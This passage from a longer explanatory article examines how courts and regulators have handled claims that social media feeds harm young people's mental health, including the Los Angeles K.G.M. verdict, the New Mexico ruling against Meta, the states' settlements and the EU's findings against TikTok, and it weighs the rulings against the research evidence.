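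Assigning individuals would still miss effects that spread between friends. Felton recommends trials that assign whole groups for this reason, so each school could get one version of the feed. Such trials need more people because pupils at the same school resemble each other. If 2% of the variation in symptoms lies between schools and each school supplies 100 pupils, the trial needs roughly three times as many pupils. Detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between just two versions would then take about 47 schools per version, before any baseline adjustment. Even that trial would barely change creators' incentives, so measuring the full effect of a new design would require introducing it to whole countries or language areas at different times.

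## What have courts and regulators decided, and how have feeds changed?

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that the design of Instagram and YouTube had substantially contributed to one woman's mental health problems. The jurors were not allowed to hold the companies liable for recommending other people's posts, so the verdict does not settle whether recommended content harmed her. In August a New Mexico judge found that Meta's platforms had contributed to a mental health crisis among young people, but did not order Meta to change how its algorithms choose posts. Meta and Snap have since settled other cases without a decision on cause.

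### How a court's question differs from a scientist's

Most research on feeds estimates average effects across many people, whereas a civil court has to decide whether a company's conduct contributed to one person's injury. The court usually needs to find only that this is more likely than not. In California, the conduct must have been a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. The standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), defines this as something that, in a reasonable person's view, played a part in the harm. A remote or trivial part is not enough, but the conduct need not be the only cause. An optional sentence adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it.

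The two questions can have different answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 130 of every 1,000 teenagers who use a feed develop depression, and that 100 would have with a different design. If the design never prevents depression, it caused 30 of the 130 cases, or 23%. A court that knew nothing else about a depressed user would have to conclude that the design probably did not cause the illness. The probability exceeds 50% only if the design more than doubles the risk, a larger effect than the experiments and cohort studies have found.

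However, plaintiffs bring evidence about themselves, such as usage records and therapists' notes. They can also argue that a design made an existing illness worse, without having to show that they would otherwise have been well. An average effect of zero doesn't rule out injuries either, because a design could harm 30 people in every 1,000 and help 30 others.

The law also treats vulnerability differently from most statistical studies. Under the "eggshell plaintiff" rule, a defendant is responsible for the full harm it causes to someone who was unusually easy to hurt, so a company can't escape liability by showing that most users would have been unaffected.

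### The inquest into Molly Russell's death

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in 2017. In September 2022 the coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. He found that the content had contributed to her death in "a more than minimal way", a test similar to California's.

In her last six months, Molly saved, liked or shared about 16,300 posts on Instagram, of which about 2,100 (13%) concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. Walker also found that the platforms' algorithms had led to binges on such material, some of which Molly had not asked for. The 13% covers only posts she actively engaged with, so it doesn't measure what the recommender showed her. No one at the inquest could observe what would have happened to her with a different feed.

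An inquest establishes how someone died and cannot decide civil or criminal liability, so Meta did not have to pay damages or change its product as a result. But the case became central to the campaign for the UK's Online Safety Act 2023. Since July 2025, codes under that act have called on services to keep content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's recommended feeds.

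### The Los Angeles verdict

The plaintiff in the Los Angeles case, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., said she began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. She testified that she became addicted and that the addiction made her mental health problems worse. Her case was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides judge what thousands of similar lawsuits might be worth. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial.

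*Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the plaintiff's lawyers focused on endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. Meta blamed her turbulent home life and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube argued that it is more like television than social media, and that she had watched its short videos for only about a minute a day on average since they launched.

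After more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $3 million in compensation. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. It then added $3 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant for especially bad conduct. Ten of the 12 jurors consistently sided with K.G.M., one more than the law required.

Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube asked jurors whether the company was negligent in "the design or operation" of the service as a whole, whether it should have warned users of the danger, and whether the negligence and the failure to warn were each a substantial factor in causing the plaintiff harm. The jury answered yes to every question. It did not have to say which feature had harmed her, so a juror who blamed night-time notifications and one who blamed endless scrolling could both have given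 these answers.

Jurors also had to disregard the posts themselves. Section 230, part of a 1996 US law, generally shields online services from liability for what other people post. *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports that the jury instructions ruled out liability for allowing other people's content to appear or for "recommending any third-party content" to K.G.M. The verdict therefore concerns features that keep people watching, regardless of content, and doesn't cover most of what researchers mean when they ask whether a recommender harms people by sending them dieting videos.

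Before the trial, Judge Carolyn Kuhl said in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025) that Meta could argue to the jury that content had caused K.G.M.'s injuries. But she said K.G.M. had evidence that features drawing her into compulsive viewing were a substantial factor, so a jury should decide.

In June 2026 Kuhl refused the companies a new trial. According to The American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026), the judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform". Such a ruling means that the evidence was strong enough for a jury to reach the verdict, not that the judge would have reached it too. Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) and *YouTube joins Meta in appealing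 jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

### What New Mexico's courts found about cause

New Mexico's case against Meta had two phases, and only the second decided whether Meta's platforms harm mental health. In the first, a jury considered whether Meta had misled people about the risks. Misleading people can violate the state's Unfair Practices Act even if no one becomes ill. The jurors had to count the people under 18 who used the platform because they were not properly informed of the risks, or who would not have used it if they had been. On 24 March 2026 they found 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

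In the second phase, Judge Bryan Biedscheid, sitting without a jury, ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that the general public shares (*Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, New Mexico First Judicial District Court, 6 August 2026). He found that Meta's platforms were a substantial contributing factor in a youth mental health crisis, which also burdened schools, hospitals and the police. The ruling covers more than feeds, because the nuisance included the sexual exploitation of children by adults who reached them through the platforms.

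Internal documents supported the claim that Meta knew about compulsive use. A 2022 presentation reported that 18.3% of teenagers using Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use. A 2023 document described the ranking of posts for teenagers as "especially driven by engagement terms". Arvind Narayanan, an expert on algorithms, testified that Meta could give less weight to passive signals and ask users more often what they value.

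The evidence on population-wide harm was weaker. Zachary Ward, an expert for the state, used a 2023 survey of New Mexico pupils to estimate how many of the young people with each problem would not have had it without social media. Ward adjusted for other factors the survey recorded.

| Problem | Group | Share attributed to social media |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms of depression | Young people | 26% |
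| Symptoms of anxiety | Middle and high school pupils | 20% |
| Less than eight hours' sleep | Middle and high school pupils | 15% |
| Disordered eating behaviour | Middle school pupils | 40% |

Ward also reviewed the medical literature, but these percentages depend on treating the association that remains after adjustment as causal, which a single survey can't justify.

Facebook's arrival at US colleges provides stronger evidence. Braghieri and colleagues estimated that it raised the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%, which would mean Facebook accounted for about 7% of cases, compared with Ward's figure of 26%. Ward studied younger people and all of today's social media, so the true figure in New Mexico could well be higher than 7%, but a survey like Ward's is not strong evidence that it is 26%.

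Judge Biedscheid preferred the state's experts to Meta's, who said research had not definitively established that social media causes mental health problems. The judge called the approach of Meta's experts too restrictive because it left out relevant evidence, such as what doctors and teachers had seen. One of the state's experts, the psychologist Jean Twenge, testified that most longitudinal studies confirm that social media use leads to depression. The two large within-person cohorts described earlier produced conflicting results on this question, so the research is less settled than her testimony suggests.

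Biedscheid wrote in the ruling that even without these estimates, features that display popularity and encourage use at all hours would very probably increase anxiety, depression and loss of sleep. This is a plausible judgement about how the features work, and the evidence on sleep gives it some support, but it does not show how many teenagers became ill.

### What the New Mexico court did about the algorithm

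Judge Biedscheid found that recommendations can create harmful feedback loops and lead users down rabbit holes, but refused the state's requests about the design of Meta's algorithms. The judge reasoned that the requests were too vague to measure, would interfere unreasonably with Meta's business, and would probably violate Section 230 and the First Amendment by changing how the platforms display content.

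The court left infinite scroll and autoplay in place for similar reasons. Meta's competitors use them too, and the court had no power over those companies. Biedscheid thought that restricting Meta alone could unreasonably damage its business, and that lawmakers or the executive branch should make industry-wide rules.

| Part of the platform | What Meta must do for New Mexico users under 18 |
|---|---|
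| Choice of posts | Explain rabbit holes, and how to reset the algorithm, in information screens for new users |
| Infinite scroll and autoplay | No change |
| Push notifications | Stop most of them from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours |
| Like counts | Hide them unless a parent agrees to show them |
| Time | Limit use to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram |
| Suggested accounts | Never recommend a minor's account to an adult who is not connected to them |

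The last item does restrict a recommender, but it covers only which people Meta suggests as contacts, not which posts it recommends, so a teenager whose feed is full of dieting videos would still get them.

The time limit would affect few people, since 90 hours a month is about three hours a day. Shen and colleagues found more depressive symptoms among London pupils above that level. The cap covers only Meta's apps, so a teenager who reaches it can move to TikTok. Someone who watches dieting videos on Instagram for an hour each day never reaches it.

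Meta must pay $567 million into a fund, on top of the $375 million penalty. The fund includes $420 million for treatment and $90 million for screening and assessment. The state had proposed a 15-year programme, but Biedscheid limited it to five years and reduced the amount because other companies share responsibility. The fund may help young people regardless of what caused their illness, since a therapist doesn't need to know how much of a patient's depression came from Instagram.

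PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* reports that the measures apply only in New Mexico, that Meta has no deadline for introducing them and that the company said it would appeal. If the measures take effect there first, researchers could compare changes in New Mexico with those in neighbouring states. The comparison would test time limits, notifications and like counts, but not the ranking of posts.

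### Did the verdicts outrun the science?

Critics argue that the courts drew a false distinction between design and content. Above the Law, a legal news site, asks readers to imagine an Instagram with the same endless scroll, autoplay and recommendations, but where every video shows paint drying. Nobody would become addicted to it, the site argues. On this view, the features do harm only through the posts they deliver, and Section 230 protects companies from liability for those posts.

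The example shows that content is necessary, but design can still matter. Suppose a teenager watches dull videos for five minutes whether or not the feed ends, but watches interesting ones for 40 minutes if the feed ends and 120 if it does not. The endless feed then adds 80 minutes when the videos are interesting and none when they are dull. If those 80 minutes replace sleep, the design has contributed to the harm, whatever the videos were about.

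The argument is stronger against claims about recommendation, because a recommender works by choosing content. If a feed harms someone by showing 20 dieting videos instead of 20 cooking videos, there is no separate design feature to blame. Critics compare this choice to a newspaper editor's decisions about what to print, which the First Amendment protects. Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed* reports that law professor Eric Goldman expects editorial freedom to be one of the grounds on which the companies could challenge the Los Angeles verdict.

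Courts have not agreed on how to treat recommendations. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that TikTok's algorithm was the company's own expressive activity, so Section 230 did not protect it from certain claims over a dangerous challenge video shown to a ten-year-old. The ruling helps plaintiffs get past Section 230, but treating recommendations as expression may also strengthen a free-speech defence. Judge Biedscheid cited the case in holding Meta liable, but declined to order changes to the algorithm, partly because of the First Amendment.

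Plaintiffs and their supporters reply that the lawsuits are about products. *Jury Finds Meta and Google Negligent in Landmark Social Media Addiction Case*, by the privacy group EPIC, compares social media to a charger that starts a fire or an airbag that fails in a crash. The New Mexico Department of Justice says it deliberately sued Meta over how it designed and maintained its products, not as a publisher. The comparison to faulty products suits a notification at 2 a.m. better than a recommended video, because a faulty charger is dangerous for anyone, while the same fitness video may encourage one viewer and distress another.

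The second complaint is that the evidence of causation was too weak. *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* (2025), a Law.com article, reports that Kuhl let the plaintiffs' experts testify even though many of the studies they relied on were correlational. Goldman also expects the companies to argue that K.G.M.'s lawyers did not clearly separate the effects of social media from those of earlier trauma.

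K.G.M.'s lawyers did not have to show that social media was the only or main cause. *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a statement from the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents her, quotes Kuhl's finding that the evidence was enough to support the jury's conclusion on Instagram's design. The group says the trial revealed what executives knew about the harm.

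The criticism is stronger against the New Mexico ruling than against the Los Angeles verdict. The Los Angeles jurors heard about one woman's history over roughly a month of testimony and argument, and they could be right about her even if average effects are small and most users come to no harm. Because their verdict concerns only her, it is little evidence about anyone else. The New Mexico court made claims about a whole population, which research can test, and it accepted precise estimates that the research does not support. A court can still reasonably act before the science is settled, because people may be harmed while it waits.

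### Settlements with the states and in the autumn trial

On 26 August 2026 Meta settled a case in which US states accused it of designing addictive products for children. It agreed to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories up to $17.1 billion (News From The States, *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B*, 2026). A separate agreement with Texas could bring the total to about $18 billion (AEI, *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception*, 2026). Meta may pay less because some of the money depends on conditions.

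Meta also agreed to change Facebook and Instagram. *Meta will pay up to $18 billion to settle states' lawsuit* (Holt, 2026) reports that the company called on YouTube and TikTok to join it in setting time limits for teenagers. The settlement includes an optional non-algorithmic feed, which addresses the concern about recommended content more directly than anything the New Mexico court ordered.

Offering a non-algorithmic feed as an option may change little, however. Instagram already had a time-ordered view, and people still spent most of their time on recommended videos. Users who switch may keep seeing similar posts, as in the experiment on X. A non-algorithmic feed would probably help most if it were the default for new teenage users, before a recommender had influenced whom they follow.

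A second Los Angeles bellwether trial might have addressed eating disorders more directly, because the two teenagers suing blamed addictive design for their depression, anxiety and eating disorders (Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026). Meta settled with them at the end of October, avoiding the trial (CBS News, *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial*, 2026). Snap settled on 2 November, during jury selection and two days before opening statements were due (Kitson, *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta*, 2026).

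A settlement does not establish whether a company's feeds caused harm. A company may pay because it expects to lose, but also because a trial would be expensive, embarrassing or unpredictable. Plaintiffs may accept because they need the money or do not want to testify about their illness. The $18 billion is some evidence of the risk Meta thought it faced in court, but it can't be used to estimate how many teenagers its feeds have harmed.

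### The European case against TikTok

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create, including risks to mental well-being and to children, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. A platform can break this law by failing to assess these risks, so European regulators can act without showing that a feed injured a particular person.

On 6 February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breaches the Digital Services Act, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. The Commission said TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm users, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use such as how much time minors spend on the app at night. It also considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss.

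The Commission suggested that TikTok phase out features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender. This goes further than the New Mexico order, which required none of these changes. TikTok rejected the findings as false. They are preliminary, so they impose no penalty, and TikTok can examine the evidence and respond. A final decision against TikTok could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

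The Commission's case, like the Los Angeles verdict, is mainly about compulsive use. Masciantonio and Gugushvili's experiment gives this focus some support, since turning off TikTok's personalisation reduced compulsive use but did not measurably improve mental health. Requiring feeds that are easier to leave may be worthwhile in itself, but regulators should not assume it will reduce depression or eating disorders.

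The Commission also plans a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law that is expected to cover addictive design, manipulative interfaces and unfair personalisation. It could apply to many services too small for the strictest duties in the Digital Services Act. Its effect on feeds will depend on whether lawmakers ban particular features or only require companies to treat users fairly, which would leave courts to decide what counts as fair.

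### What platforms have changed themselves

Companies began to limit some recommendations well before the verdicts. In December 2021 TikTok said it was testing ways to avoid showing a series of similar videos on subjects such as extreme dieting, fitness and sadness. In November 2023 YouTube said that, for US teenagers, it would limit repeated recommendations of videos that idealise certain body weights, fitness levels or physical features. It later extended this to other countries. Both policies allow a single video of this kind but try to prevent a long run of them.

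Instagram announced in January 2024 that it would stop showing teenagers posts about eating disorders and self-harm, even those shared by friends. That September it introduced Teen Accounts, which are private by default and have stricter content settings. It added the PG-13 policy in 2025. Biedscheid found that Meta had significantly improved its protections for adolescents during the New Mexico lawsuit. The order bars Meta from weakening the required protections for five years without the state's agreement or the court's permission.

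Most independent tests have had discouraging results, including Amnesty's test of TikTok and Accountable Tech's test of Teen Accounts. In *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), the former Meta engineer Arturo Béjar and several research and campaign groups examined 47 of Instagram's safety tools for teenagers and judged 30 of them ineffective or no longer available. Meta called the report misleading.

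For a 2024 report, CCDH simulated a 13-year-old girl in the US who had just watched a YouTube video about eating disorders. About a third of the videos that YouTube suggested next contained what CCDH considered harmful eating disorder content. The suggestions next to a video tend to resemble that video, so this figure doesn't describe the girl's whole feed. But a limit on repeated recommendations should matter most for a user who has just shown an interest in the subject.

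These tests show that the protections let some restricted content through, but not whether they reduce exposure to it. An account that receives ten dieting videos might have received 30 under the old rules. To find out, researchers could run pairs of accounts that behave identically, one registered to a 15-year-old and the other to an adult, and compare what they receive. Meta and YouTube could answer the question more easily by withholding a new limit from a random group of adult volunteers.
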